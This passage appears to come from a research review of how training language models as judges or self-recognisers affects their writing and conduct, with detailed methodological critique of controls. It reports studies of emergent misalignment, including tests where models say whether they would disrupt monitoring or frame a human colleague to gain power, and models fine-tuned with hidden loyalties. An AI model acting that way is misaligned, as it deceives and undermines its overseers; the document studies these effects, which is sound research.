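No published study appears to have run either control on models trained as judges by reinforcement learning to make them better at solving mathematics. The random-label control would be especially useful there, because Duo and colleagues cite work in which reinforcement learning raised scores even when the rewards were spurious. The nearest substitute is a run in which Wang and colleagues gave the image model the same comparisons but rewarded it only for writing its reasoning before its answer, whichever answer it chose. It averaged 54.0 on the 22 answering benchmarks, against 53.7 for the untrained model and 56.4 for the judge. Learning to reason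 first therefore explains little of the gain. The rest depends on rewarding right verdicts, which the model may have learned to reach by looking at images more carefully, as Wang and colleagues believe, or by answering the questions itself.

### Facts learned without practice in either role

Part of the difference between checking and producing answers exists before a model is trained for either role. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts, for example that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They fine-tuned eight open models, with 3 to 14 billion weights, on ten differently worded statements of each fact. The training contained no questions or verdicts, so it favoured neither role. At each stage, they tested whether the models could supply the missing part of a fact, confirm a correct version and reject a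 false one.

Models in all four families could check a fact before they could state it. For a while, a model could tell the right cure from a wrong one but could not name it. The gap usually closed with more training. When the models were then trained on unrelated facts, they soon lost the ability to state the old ones, while their ability to check them declined more slowly and levelled off higher.

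For recalled facts, a model trained enough to produce an answer has normally already learned to recognise it. Yuxin Chen and colleagues claim the opposite for mathematics. Both results can hold, because recalling a name and deriving a result are different tasks, and Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre themselves treat the gap in recall as separate from the gap in computation. The facts study shows that the two roles can respond to the same data at different rates, so a measurement at a single point in training may find a change in only one role, even if both would have changed eventually.

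In the last phase, the researchers rewrote the statements with a new answer and continued training. The models then gave only the new answer when asked for the fact, but as judges they accepted the new answer and still accepted the old one, since the training included no statement that the old one was now false. In a system that grades its own output, such a judge would reward both answers.

Commercial models show traces of the same thing. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models whether a song had held a particular place in the American singles chart in a particular week. The models rejected a wrong song less often if it had held that place the week before or after than if it was another song from the top ten.

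## Training judgement and testing conduct and writing

When researchers train a model to judge and then test how it behaves or writes, they usually need another language model as the grader, because a program cannot mark an essay or a piece of advice the way it can mark a mathematics solution. In some of these studies the models are trained to identify who wrote a text, and in others they are trained to judge how good a text is.

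### Recognition training and emergent misalignment

In the most detailed experiment on conduct, reported in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models on 2,000 authorship questions like those of Panickssery, Bowman and Feng. Each question showed the model two summaries of a news article, one its own and one by Claude 2.1, and the model replied "1" or "2" to identify its own. The task is unrelated to harm or honesty.

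They combined this with a separate round of fine-tuning that causes emergent misalignment. For this round, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B and ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or unpopular aesthetic preferences. The main results for GPT-4.1 use only the aesthetic preferences, which are harmless but still make the model misbehave on other subjects. Each experiment used five random seeds.

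Tagade and colleagues measured misalignment in four ways. In the first, GPT-4o scores the model's answers to eight open questions for alignment and coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Two other tests describe situations in which the model could disrupt monitoring of its behaviour, or frame a human colleague to gain more power. The model has no tools in these tests, so they measure what it says it would do. The fourth is the error rate on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The summary figure is the unweighted average of all four.

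### Repairing a misaligned model

In the first design, recognition training came after the misaligning data. Training on the aesthetic preferences had raised GPT-4.1's average misalignment from 0.03 to 0.49. Recognition training brought it back to near the original level, but training on correct financial advice, correct medical advice or general knowledge questions worked about as well, with all four results between 0.05 and 0.08.

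TruthfulQA errors accounted for most of the average that remained after recognition training. The TruthfulQA error rate was 0.25, compared with 0.12 to 0.15 after the other three types of training. This adds about 0.06 to the average, so the other three measures must have been close to zero.

The open models responded less evenly. Correct advice worked best on both Qwen and Seed. Recognition training worked worst on Qwen, but on Seed it beat general knowledge on all three misaligning datasets.

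Tagade and colleagues suggest that a repair works by restoring abilities that the misaligning data had damaged. They tested this by training Qwen to count the words in summaries. The aesthetic preferences had badly damaged Qwen's word counting, the financial advice had damaged it slightly, and the medical advice had improved it. Word-count training partly reversed the misalignment from the aesthetic preferences, reversed the misalignment from the financial advice, and had no effect on the misalignment from the medical advice. The direction of these results fits the theory, but the amounts fit less well, because the repair was large for the financial advice even though the damage to word counting was slight. The proposed explanation, which the experiment did not test, is that word-count training also restored other abilities.

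Differences in answer length could also make a model appear repaired. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice. Forty safe examples seemed enough to realign the model, and it then stayed aligned through a second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again.

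In recognition training, every target reply is a single digit, which is far shorter than an ordinary answer. If a model answered an open question with bare digits, as some of Panickssery, Bowman and Feng's models did when asked for a summary, GPT-4o would presumably score the answer as incoherent, and it would not count as misaligned. The misalignment rate would then fall even though the model's conduct had not improved. This can't fully explain the repair, because training on correct advice, with answers of ordinary length, worked at least as well.

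### Protecting a model in advance

The second design put recognition training before the misaligning data instead of after it. All four kinds of preparatory training lowered GPT-4.1's average misalignment, but only recognition training lowered it on all four measures. Training on correct advice worsened results on TruthfulQA and improved them on the monitoring test, while training on general knowledge did the opposite.

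Results on the other two models were mixed. Recognition training gave Qwen the lowest average misalignment after the aesthetic preferences and the financial advice. Correct advice had been the best repair, but as preparation it left Qwen more misaligned by risky financial advice than no preparation did. On Seed, recognition training protected best against the aesthetic preferences and the medical advice, but correct medical advice protected better against the financial advice.

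Tagade and colleagues seem right to call the overall advantage mild and to put more weight on its consistency, since recognition training never made results substantially worse. The finding that only recognition training lowered all four measures is more fragile, because it comes from one misaligning dataset and a small change in a single measure could overturn it.

### Random labels

Another version of the training kept the same questions but set the correct reply to "1" or "2" at random. Tagade and colleagues call this identity confusion. On Qwen and Seed, adding this training before or after the misaligning data caused more misalignment than that data alone.

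OpenAI's safety checks rejected every GPT-4.1 model that had gone through both kinds of training, so the effect on GPT-4.1 could not be measured. The same checks had accepted the models trained on the aesthetic preferences alone, so random labels probably made some difference. The rejections don't show how large that difference was or what kind of harm triggered them.

The version with random labels controls for answer format, because it has the same articles, summaries and one-digit reply format as ordinary recognition training and differs only in whether the replies are correct. If a habit of short answers were enough to protect a model, random labels should have protected it too, but they made it worse, at least on Qwen and Seed.

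It is less clear whether the harm has anything to do with identity. About half of the random labels are false, and Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff showed that training on wrong answers to trivia questions can misalign a model. Training on random answers to a question such as "Which summary is longer?" might cause the same harm, but Tagade and colleagues do not report testing this. They also tested identity confusion only in combination with misaligning data, so the effect of identity confusion alone is unknown.

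### A stronger character or a simpler cause

Tagade and colleagues interpret emergent misalignment as damage to the model's default character, the helpful assistant its developer trained it to be. On this view, recognition training protects a model by strengthening that character beforehand.

As evidence, the paper reports that training on misaligning data lowered self-recognition to about chance in every case except Seed with the aesthetic preferences. When each misaligned model was asked "Who are you?" 100 times, most gave many different answers and often failed to name their real developer. But GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code still described itself correctly, and interventions based on identity also worked less well on it. Qwen became less misaligned when its standard opening instruction, which begins "You are Qwen", was left out of the misaligning training. With risky financial advice,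 omitting the instruction cut misalignment by more than half.

All of this evidence has other possible explanations. The fall in self-recognition to chance may reflect position bias. A general loss of ability is a less likely cause, at least for the medical advice, because training on it improved Qwen's word counting and still brought its self-recognition close to chance.

The confused answers to "Who are you?" may concern only the model's name. The Qwen models that Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko trained on similar advice almost always identified with a misaligned AI system, which looks like a fairly stable self-description. A model can apparently be confused about who made it and still describe its behaviour consistently.

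The result with Qwen's opening instruction may be due to a change in the prompt. If the tests restored the instruction, the test prompt differed from the training prompt, and habits learned under one prompt may appear less often under another. For example, the insecure-code model's description of itself was normal until the prompt asked it to reply as a Python string, a format that resembles its training data.

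The repair experiment also fits the character theory poorly. The summaries for that training came from the misaligned model, so the model was learning to recognise text it had written while misaligned. If this strengthened whatever character the model had at the time, misalignment should have persisted or grown. Tagade and colleagues avoid the problem by attributing repair to restored abilities and only prevention to character. The same training could work in both ways, but a theory with two mechanisms is harder to refute.

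Training a model on a false but consistent identity would be a better test. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues taught one model to claim another model's text, and researchers could do the same before the misaligning training. If the protection survived, it would have come from learning a consistent task and not from the model's knowledge of its own text. The evidence so far supports the narrower claim that training on authorship questions can change a model's conduct on unrelated subjects, and that the direction of the change depends on whether the labels are correct. A developer who used this training as a defence would also have to check the model's judging, because it can increase the model's preference for its own text.

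### Adding judgements of quality to instruction data

Training a model to judge responses teaches it what good writing is, unlike training it on authorship questions. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of such training in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 2 70B on 3,200 instructions with human-written responses, and another copy on the same data plus 1,630 judging examples. In each judging example, the model reads an instruction and a response, writes a brief justification and gives a score out of five.

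The extra examples raised the judge's agreement with human rankings of pairs of responses from 65.1% to 78.7%. The writing hardly changed. GPT-4 compared the two copies' answers to 256 prompts and preferred the copy with judging practice 30.5% of the time and the other copy 30.9%, with ties in the rest. On MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions graded out of ten, the copy with judging practice scored 6.78 and the other scored 6.85.

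One large difference appeared on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the copy with judging practice scored 60.3% and the copy without it scored 50.7%. The model had scored 56.8% before any fine-tuning, so much of the difference comes from a decline in the second copy that the judging examples prevented in the first.

The prose may have stayed the same because of where the judging examples came from. The copy trained only on instructions had written the justifications, and Yuan and colleagues kept those whose scores agreed with the human rankings. The second copy was therefore learning from text much like its own, with little new style to imitate. The 3,200 ordinary responses would also have helped preserve its writing style. This experiment shows that judging practice can be added to a model's training without changing its writing much, but it did not test training on judging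 alone.

### Training on critiques and verdicts

*Critique Fine-Tuning* trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model without instruction training, on 50,000 critiques by GPT-4o and no ordinary responses. The model's MT-Bench score rose from 4.79 to 6.49. A copy trained on GPT-4o's own answers to the same questions scored 5.38, and one trained on existing answers that GPT-4o had checked scored 5.41.

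These controls make it unlikely that the gain came only from the choice of questions or from imitating GPT-4o. But about two thirds of the questions were mathematical, so many of the answers were probably calculations, whereas a critique explains something to a reader in prose. Writing explanations is closer to what a chatbot does, and practice at it could raise a conversation score even if the model learned nothing about quality.

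Results on IFEval, which tests whether a response obeys explicit instructions such as including at least ten placeholders in an email, are consistent with this. Under strict scoring, the critique-trained model followed 33.5% of the instructions, and the two copies trained on answers followed 32.5% and 32.8%. Critique training thus hardly improved instruction following, even though graders liked the resulting replies much better.

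Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, claim more broadly that learning to judge improves a model's general ability. They trained the base version of Qwen2.5-32B in two stages, first on written judgements and then by DPO on pairs of judgements. They used about 40,000 items, with roughly four judging examples for every ordinary one. The trained model was about as capable as the assistant version released by Qwen's developer. It scored 8.89 against 8.82 on MT-Bench, and 7.31 against 7.41 on AlignBench, a Chinese test of chat responses. Across seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and conversation, it averaged 83.4 against 83.1.

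Matching a commercial assistant with so little data is impressive, but it doesn't show that training on judgements caused the result. Yu and colleagues included the ordinary chat examples to preserve general ability, and they don't report scores on these tests for the raw model or for a copy trained only on the chat examples. A strong raw model may need very little chat data to behave like an assistant. It is safer to conclude only that a model can still write well after training mostly on judgements.

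Written critiques may help less when a model can already hold a conversation. Wang and colleagues took the same image model that they had trained by reinforcement learning and tried supervised training on 40,000 comparisons with explanations written by GPT. Its average on general questions about images fell from 57.4 to 56.0, while its average on two judging benchmarks stayed at 62.0. Since the model became no better at judging, the fall is weak evidence about how better judging affects other abilities. It may come only from imitating another model's explanations.

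Reinforcement learning on the bare preference labels raised the average on general questions to 60.7. Wang and colleagues also tested the model as an agent that operates a computer, which is closer to conduct than answering a question is. Compared with the original model's direct answers, its score rose from 2.7 to 3.5 on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, and from 14.0 to 16.3 on a set of web tasks. Training on judgements therefore at least did not damage this ability, whereas a version trained to answer questions scored zero on the desktop tasks. The improvements are too small to show much more. Longer training might not have increased them, because general performance peaked at about step 350 and then began to decline.

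These studies all measure how well a model writes or answers, not how its style or opinions change. A judge trained to reward brevity might start to write more briefly and keep the same benchmark score. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* tested the opposite direction, from training on writing to judgement. It tracked a feature of style and found that training changed the model's writing far more than its taste as a judge. No published study appears to have trained a model only on bare verdicts about prose and then measured the same features in the model's own prose.

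### Shared weights and rewards

A judge can also influence writing when a developer uses its scores as rewards for a generator. This trains the generator's writing directly, and would do so even if the scores came from a different model or a person. The resulting change is therefore not evidence that judge training carries over to writing through shared weights.

Yuan and colleagues used both routes. After the training described above, their model wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer three times. They paired the answers with the highest and lowest average scores for DPO. The model trained on 3,964 such pairs won 55.5% of comparisons with the previous version and lost 11.7%, with the rest tied. After a second round, with 6,942 new pairs, the model won 47.7% of comparisons with its predecessor and lost 12.5%.

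Adding judging examples to the training data had barely affected the model's writing, but using the judge's scores as rewards changed it a great deal. Average answer length grew from 1,092 to 1,552 and then to 2,552, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may account for some of the wins. The model's accuracy as a judge also rose slightly, from 78.7% to 80.4% and then 81.7%, although these rounds added no judging examples.

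The reward route is easiest to see when the judge and generator are separate networks, because the judge's training then can't affect the generator through shared weights. Yu and colleagues used their trained judge to choose DPO pairs for another model, whose AlignBench score rose from 7.20 to 7.60. When GPT-4o chose the pairs, the score rose to 7.40.

The distinction is harder to see when a model is trained on its own judgements. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, train a model to be more likely to write the answers it approves of as a judge. They point out that the two roles should not match exactly. Asked to name a noble gas, a model will answer "helium" far more often than "oganesson", but as a judge it should accept both. The model can therefore learn to judge "oganesson" correct without having to write it more often.

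To allow for this, Rodriguez and colleagues compare an answer's probability when the prompt asks for a correct answer with its probability when the prompt asks for an incorrect one. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$, the adjusted score is

$$s(y) = \log P(y \mid x, \text{correct}) - \log P(y \mid x, \text{incorrect}).$$

Suppose a short email that ignores the instructions has log-probabilities of −40 and −36 under the two prompts, and a longer email that follows the instructions has −90 and −95 (these numbers are invented). The short email is far more probable, but subtracting the second log-probability from the first gives it an adjusted score of −4, compared with +5 for the longer email. The subtraction removes much of the advantage an answer gets from being short or common.

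The formula comes from an idealised agent that never gives an answer it believes to be wrong when asked for a correct one, and never gives one it believes to be right when asked for an incorrect one. For such an agent, the odds that the judge accepts an answer are

$$\frac{P_V(y)}{1-P_V(y)} = \frac{P(y \mid x, \text{correct})}{P(y \mid x, \text{incorrect})} \cdot r(y),$$

where $P_V(y)$ is the probability that the judge says the answer is valid. The factor $r(y)$ compares how readily the agent chooses $y$ as a wrong answer when it believes $y$ is wrong with how readily it chooses $y$ as a right answer when it believes $y$ is right. Rodriguez and colleagues treat this factor as 1, which assumes that an answer is equally common in both situations. Taking logarithms then makes the judge's log-odds equal to the adjusted score.

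Training uses the same kind of logistic loss as DPO to raise the adjusted score of the answer that the judge rates higher and lower the other answer's score. On tests of instruction-following, programming and knowledge of categories, this improved the correlation between the two roles by up to 0.27 over the strongest earlier method. The generator's scores also became better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones.

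Like DPO on answers, this method trains the generator, but it also trains the verdicts wherever correct labels are available. The generator's improvement therefore doesn't show that training on judging alone improves writing. The gap the method is meant to close, between what a model writes and what it would approve of as a judge, is more informative. It exists in models that already use the same weights for both roles, so sharing weights is evidently not enough to close it.

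## Side effects of fine-tuning and the controls for them

Fine-tuning also changes a model in ways unrelated to what the training data is meant to teach. For example, it can weaken other abilities or make answers more confident. These side effects can be mistaken for an effect of training in one role on performance in the other. Having every judge grade every set of texts doesn't remove them, because they affect the tuned judge whichever texts it grades.

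### General damage

If an update makes the right verdicts more probable but the model's emails worse, nothing in a set of verdicts will correct the emails.

Some evidence of side effects comes from models that researchers fine-tune to have a deliberate flaw, such as a hidden loyalty, so that they can practise detecting it. Tests in 2026 found that most of these models did well on MMLU's knowledge questions but, compared with the originals, followed instructions less reliably, predicted ordinary web text less well and expressed less consistent preferences. A group of Qwen models with 14 billion weights each mentioned fictional names from their training documents in 15.2% of 18,584 replies. In a sample of 300 such replies, 41% answered prompts unrelated to the subject. Some of these effects may come from the implanted flaw showing up more often than intended, rather than from a loss of ability.

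After fine-tuning, one of the flawed models used its reasoning format correctly 56% of the time, down from 100%, probably because its developers trained it on examples without reasoning. A judge trained only on verdicts could develop the same problem.

A decline on tasks that belong to neither role is a sign that fine-tuning has damaged the model's general abilities. A knowledge test alone can miss this damage, so it is better to test instruction following and how well the model predicts ordinary text. Comparing the fine-tuned model with one given control training accounts only for the damage that both kinds of training cause.

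### Overtraining and learning rate

A model may learn its task early and then go on changing. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, looked for this in emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and twelve open models on insecure code, and a second copy of each on secure code. For the open models, they saved checkpoints during training and measured both the coding and the conduct of each one. The conduct test had the model complete 240 neutral sentence openings, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the results for alignment from 0 to 10. If $C_t$ is the security of the model's code at step $t$, its progress on the task is

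$$\frac{C_0 - C_t}{C_0 - C_{\text{final}}}.$$

A run counted as misaligned if it scored significantly lower than the copy trained on secure code. Seven runs ended up misaligned. These runs had made an average of 93% of their progress by the last checkpoint before the difference became significant, with a range of 75% to 100%. Both DeepSeek-V3.1 runs had made at least 93% of their progress by step 8 of 40.

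These checkpoints may be less safe than they look, because a difference that is not statistically significant can still be real. The title is also slightly overstated. The secure-code copies trained for just as long, so the misalignment required long training on insecure code, not just long training.

The delay before misalignment also depends on the subject of the training data. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all twelve models became misaligned, on average after only 38.6% of their progress on the task. No checkpoint had learned 90% of the task while its conduct remained unchanged. Reckless medical advice is much closer than insecure code to what the conduct test measures, which may be why the models became misaligned as they learned the task.

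In an experiment on judging, the equivalent sign would be a shift in the model's judgments that appears only after accuracy in the trained role has levelled off. Testing both roles at several checkpoints would reveal it. St. Amand and colleagues trained for 20 passes over 80 examples but report results only for the finished models, so the shifts they found could have appeared early or late in training.

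The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, also affects alignment. OpenAI's service does not release intermediate checkpoints of GPT-4o, so Schreiber and Goldstein retrained it at 3% of the default rate. The model kept 97.7% of its performance on the task, while the gap in alignment between the insecure and secure copies shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56.

Training for more steps does not always make up for a lower learning rate. In experiments that tried to train unwanted behaviour out of a Qwen model with 235 billion weights, dividing the learning rate by $N$ sometimes left the behaviour in place even after $6N$ times as many steps. A study that varies only the number of examples may therefore miss an effect that would appear at a different learning rate.

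### Sharper answers with the same ranking

A preference score can also rise simply because the judge has become more confident. Suppose a judge compares its own text with a rival's in 100 pairs and prefers its own in 70. Before training, it gives the text it prefers a probability of 0.60. Its own text therefore gets 0.60 in 70 pairs and 0.40 in the other 30, for an average of 0.54. After training, the judge makes the same choices but gives the text it prefers a probability of 0.80, so the average rises to 0.62 and self-preference seems to have increased.

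If the judge picks its own text in a share $w$ of the pairs, always with confidence $c$, its score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + (2w - 1)\left(c - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

Sharper probabilities magnify any bias the judge already has. With $w = 0.3$, the same change in confidence lowers the score from 0.46 to 0.38, and with $w = 0.5$ it has no effect. Flatter probabilities move the score towards 0.5, which can hide a bias.

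Training on one-token verdicts encourages more confident answers, because the loss keeps falling as the probability of the correct digit approaches 1, even after that digit is the most likely reply. Panickssery and colleagues saw this in GPT-3.5, whose scores for individual pairs clustered near the extremes and around 0.5 after recognition training. A judge that always picks the same position scores about 0.5.

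More confident answers can't explain their whole result, though. Before training, GPT-3.5 reversed its verdict in about 58% of pairs when the summaries swapped places. In a reversed pair, its preference for its own summary can't average more than 0.75 across the two orders. Even if it had favoured its own summary with complete certainty in every other pair, its overall average could not have exceeded $0.42 + 0.58 \times 0.75 = 0.855$. After training on XSum, its preference on XSum was 0.898. Some verdicts must have changed, unless XSum had far fewer reversals than the average.

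The same check casts doubt on one finding in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* When asked which story was more creative, Zephyr's judges increasingly favoured longer stories, with the length coefficient rising by about two thirds. But the standard deviation of their probabilities more than doubled, from 0.16 to 0.34, so sharper answers could account for the entire rise. OLMo-2's length coefficient grew about twentyfold while the standard deviation rose only from 0.14 to 0.25, so sharper answers can't account for that rise.

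The simplest control is to report the share of verdicts next to the average probability. A finer one uses log-odds, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, which increase by a factor of 3.4 when the probability goes from 0.60 to 0.80. A researcher can estimate the factor by which fine-tuning multiplies the log-odds on pairs in which neither text is the judge's own, then apply it to the original judge's answers about its own texts. Any remaining difference between the adjusted original and the tuned judge is a change in what the judge prefers.

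Replacing scores with ranks removes any effect of the spacing between them. In two of the combinations where they used judges' scores as rewards, Kim and Choi replaced each group of eight scores with fixed values that kept only the order. The animal preference passed to the trained copy about as strongly as before, so in those two cases the order of the scores was enough to transmit it.

### Collapse to one answer

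A model trained to reply "1" or "2" may come to favour one of the digits regardless of the texts' content. Averaging over both orders hides this bias, but it can be detected by checking whether the model chooses a different text when the two swap places. Such reversals are common even without fine-tuning, so the rate after training needs to be compared with the rate before. Panickssery and colleagues measured average reversal rates of 25% for GPT-4 and 89% for Llama 2.

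A study can set limits on collapse in advance. Nik Khah and Bahreini required each judge's probabilities to have a standard deviation of at least 0.07 across pairs and to differ by no more than 0.45 on average between the two orders of each pair. On pairs of real stories, every judge stayed within both limits, including those that failed to choose an intact story over a scrambled one when asked about creativity. A judge may therefore answer sensibly about one kind of text but by position about another.

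A judge that sees one text at a time can collapse into giving every text the same answer. In Panickssery and colleagues' tests before fine-tuning, GPT-4 rarely claimed a summary as its own, whereas GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tended to claim summaries regardless of who had written them. St. Amand and colleagues corrected for this by giving the model's own texts and other models' texts equal weight, so a judge that accepts everything scores 0.5. They also asked each question twice, swapping which of the two reply tokens meant acceptance.

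### Too few seeds, models or prompts

Training the same model twice on the same data can give different results if the random seed changes. Schreiber and Goldstein ran nearly all of their open models with two seeds. They would have counted two misaligned models using only the first seed and five using only the second. Qwen3-30B-Base shifted by an insignificant 0.34 points with one seed and by a highly significant 1.00 with the other. With the second seed, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct was significantly better aligned after training on insecure code than after training on secure code.

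Five seeds are better than two but still few. If all five shift in the same direction, a two-sided sign test gives $p = 2 \times 0.5^5 = 0.06$. If all eight of eight seeds do, $p = 0.008$. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* used five seeds, whereas Kim and Choi had 8 to 28 pairs of runs per combination.

Running more seeds can't make up for testing a narrow range of models. After training on insecure code, only open models with more than 200 billion parameters became misaligned with both seeds. A study limited to models with 7 billion parameters would have found almost no misalignment, so a null result at that size is weak evidence about larger models.

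The choice of prompts can matter just as much. The original test for emergent misalignment has eight questions, which its creators picked because the answers were interesting. They found a misalignment rate of 20% on those questions and 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, the gap between the insecure and secure copies was 11.7 percentage points on the eight questions and 6.5 on the 48. The gap on single questions ranged from 2.1 points, for a complaint about a husband, to 32.1, for a question about what the model would wish for. The main conduct tests in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* include the same eight questions.

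An effect can depend on the wording of a single sentence. In one of Kim and Choi's combinations, the trained copies moved away from the judge's favourite animal. This reversal disappeared when the judge's system prompt expressed the same love of elephants or tigers in different words, with the seeds unchanged.

A study that tests many combinations will find some effects by chance. At a 5% threshold, 46 tests would produce about two false positives if there were no real effects. Kim and Choi found 24 combinations that passed a one-sided test at that level, and 17 of these also passed a stricter test corrected for the number of comparisons.

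### Choosing a control

Control training should match the main training in number of examples, reply length and number of updates. Even then, the result depends on the control task chosen. On the TruthfulQA benchmark, GPT-4o scored 75.5% before fine-tuning, 63.5% after fine-tuning on insecure code and 83.0% after fine-tuning on secure code. The model trained on insecure code therefore scored 12.0 points lower than the original model and 19.5 points lower than the control.

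A control that changes only the labels matches the main training more closely, since the texts and replies stay the same. With random labels, the model can only memorize individual examples. But a model that can't predict the label does best by giving each option a probability of 0.5, so training on random labels tends to flatten probabilities, while the main training sharpens them. Reversed labels avoid this problem because they are as easy to learn as correct ones.

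Reversed labels also help separate the effect of the labels' direction from the side effects of training. In an invented example, correct labels raise a judge's preference for its own text by 0.20 and reversed labels lower it by 0.10. The average of the two shifts, +0.05, estimates the effect of training that doesn't depend on the labels' direction. Half the difference between them, 0.15, estimates the effect of the direction. Kim and Choi used the same arithmetic on pairs of models trained under judges with different animals. The shift shared by both models varied 1.4 to 8.5 times as much as the part that depended on the animal, so measuring either model alone would mostly have shown the side effects.

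False labels can have effects of their own, however, as when random labels made misalignment worse in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*.

Keeping the judged texts fixed ensures that any change in the judgments comes from the judge. A second set of texts, on another subject or by other writers, shows whether the change extends beyond the material used in training. Neither control helps if fine-tuning has left the model unable to judge, so a competence check is needed to test for that.

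The check should involve the kind of fault that matters in the main test. Nik Khah and Bahreini's judges preferred a complete story to its first sentence alone at least 95% of the time, but they chose the right story only 50% to 70% of the time when the alternative was an intact story written for a different prompt. They could compare the text of stories but could not reliably judge how well a story fitted its prompt.

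A null result can be interpreted only if the researcher has decided beforehand how large an effect would matter. The threshold might be a shift of 0.03 in the share of comparisons a text wins, if that is enough to reorder two systems in a ranking. When the whole 95% interval lies between −0.03 and +0.03, any shift is too small to matter. An interval from −0.01 to +0.05 also includes zero, but it doesn't rule out a shift large enough to matter.

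This choice determines how many texts the study needs. If the judge sees the same texts before and after training and there is no true shift, the standard error of the measured shift is about $\sqrt{d}/n$, where $n$ is the number of independent comparisons and $d$ is the number on which the two verdicts differ. With 1,000 comparisons and 100 disagreements, the 95% interval extends about 0.02 to either side. With 200 comparisons and 20 disagreements, it extends 0.044, so the study could not rule out a shift of 0.03 even if it measured no change.

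### Which studies used which controls

In the table, "partly" means the study used a weaker form of the control, and "no" means it reports no such control. For studies that mainly measure conduct or problem solving, "frozen texts" refers to their tests of recognition or judging, since a test of writing always needs new text.

| Study | Matched unrelated training | Random or reversed labels | Several training strengths | Frozen texts | Competence check | Second family of texts | Preset smallest effect |
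|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panickssery and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | yes | partly | yes | no |
| St. Amand and colleagues | no | partly | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| *Is the Judge Its Twin?* | no | no | partly | yes | yes | partly | no |
| Kim and Choi | yes | yes | partly | yes | partly | yes | no |
| *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* | partly | yes | no | no | partly | yes | no |
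| Yuxin Chen and colleagues | no | no | partly | yes | partly | partly | no |

The most common controls, reusing old texts and adding a second collection, take little extra work, whereas each additional amount of training requires more training runs or at least more tests. Only Panickssery and colleagues deliberately varied the amount of training, using 2, 10 and 500 examples. Kim and Choi tested the copies trained on the judges' scores at nine points in training and, in two combinations, removed or doubled the part of the reward that depended on the animal. However, they report only one amount of training for the judges. The two studies marked "no" don't show whether the change in the untrained role appeared while the model was learning what it was trained to do or only afterwards.

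No study fully combines matched training with a competence check. This gap matters most for Panickssery and colleagues, whose control-trained models gave their own summaries very low scores on both questions. Testing whether those models could choose a good summary over a scrambled one would have shown whether they were still judging quality or just continuing to answer the question about length. Nik Khah and Bahreini's judges could still distinguish a story from scrambled words, but without a control copy, the effects of learning to write can't be separated from those of post-training in general.

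Yuxin Chen and colleagues compared training on checking with the same number of steps of training on solving. This is a fair comparison of the two roles, but it does not control for the effects of fine-tuning itself, because solving is the ability they wanted to measure. They also did not include a control with random labels, so they cannot rule out the objection that checking contains solving for their models.

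The empty last column limits what the null results can show. Nik Khah and Bahreini afterwards calculated a bound of 2.7 points for an average pair, which would exclude a preset effect of 5 points but not one of 2 points. Kim and Choi describe combinations without a clear result as undetected rather than absent.

Researchers can fill some of these gaps without new training. Those who kept their fine-tuned models can run a competence check on them, and those who saved the individual probabilities can count how many verdicts changed.
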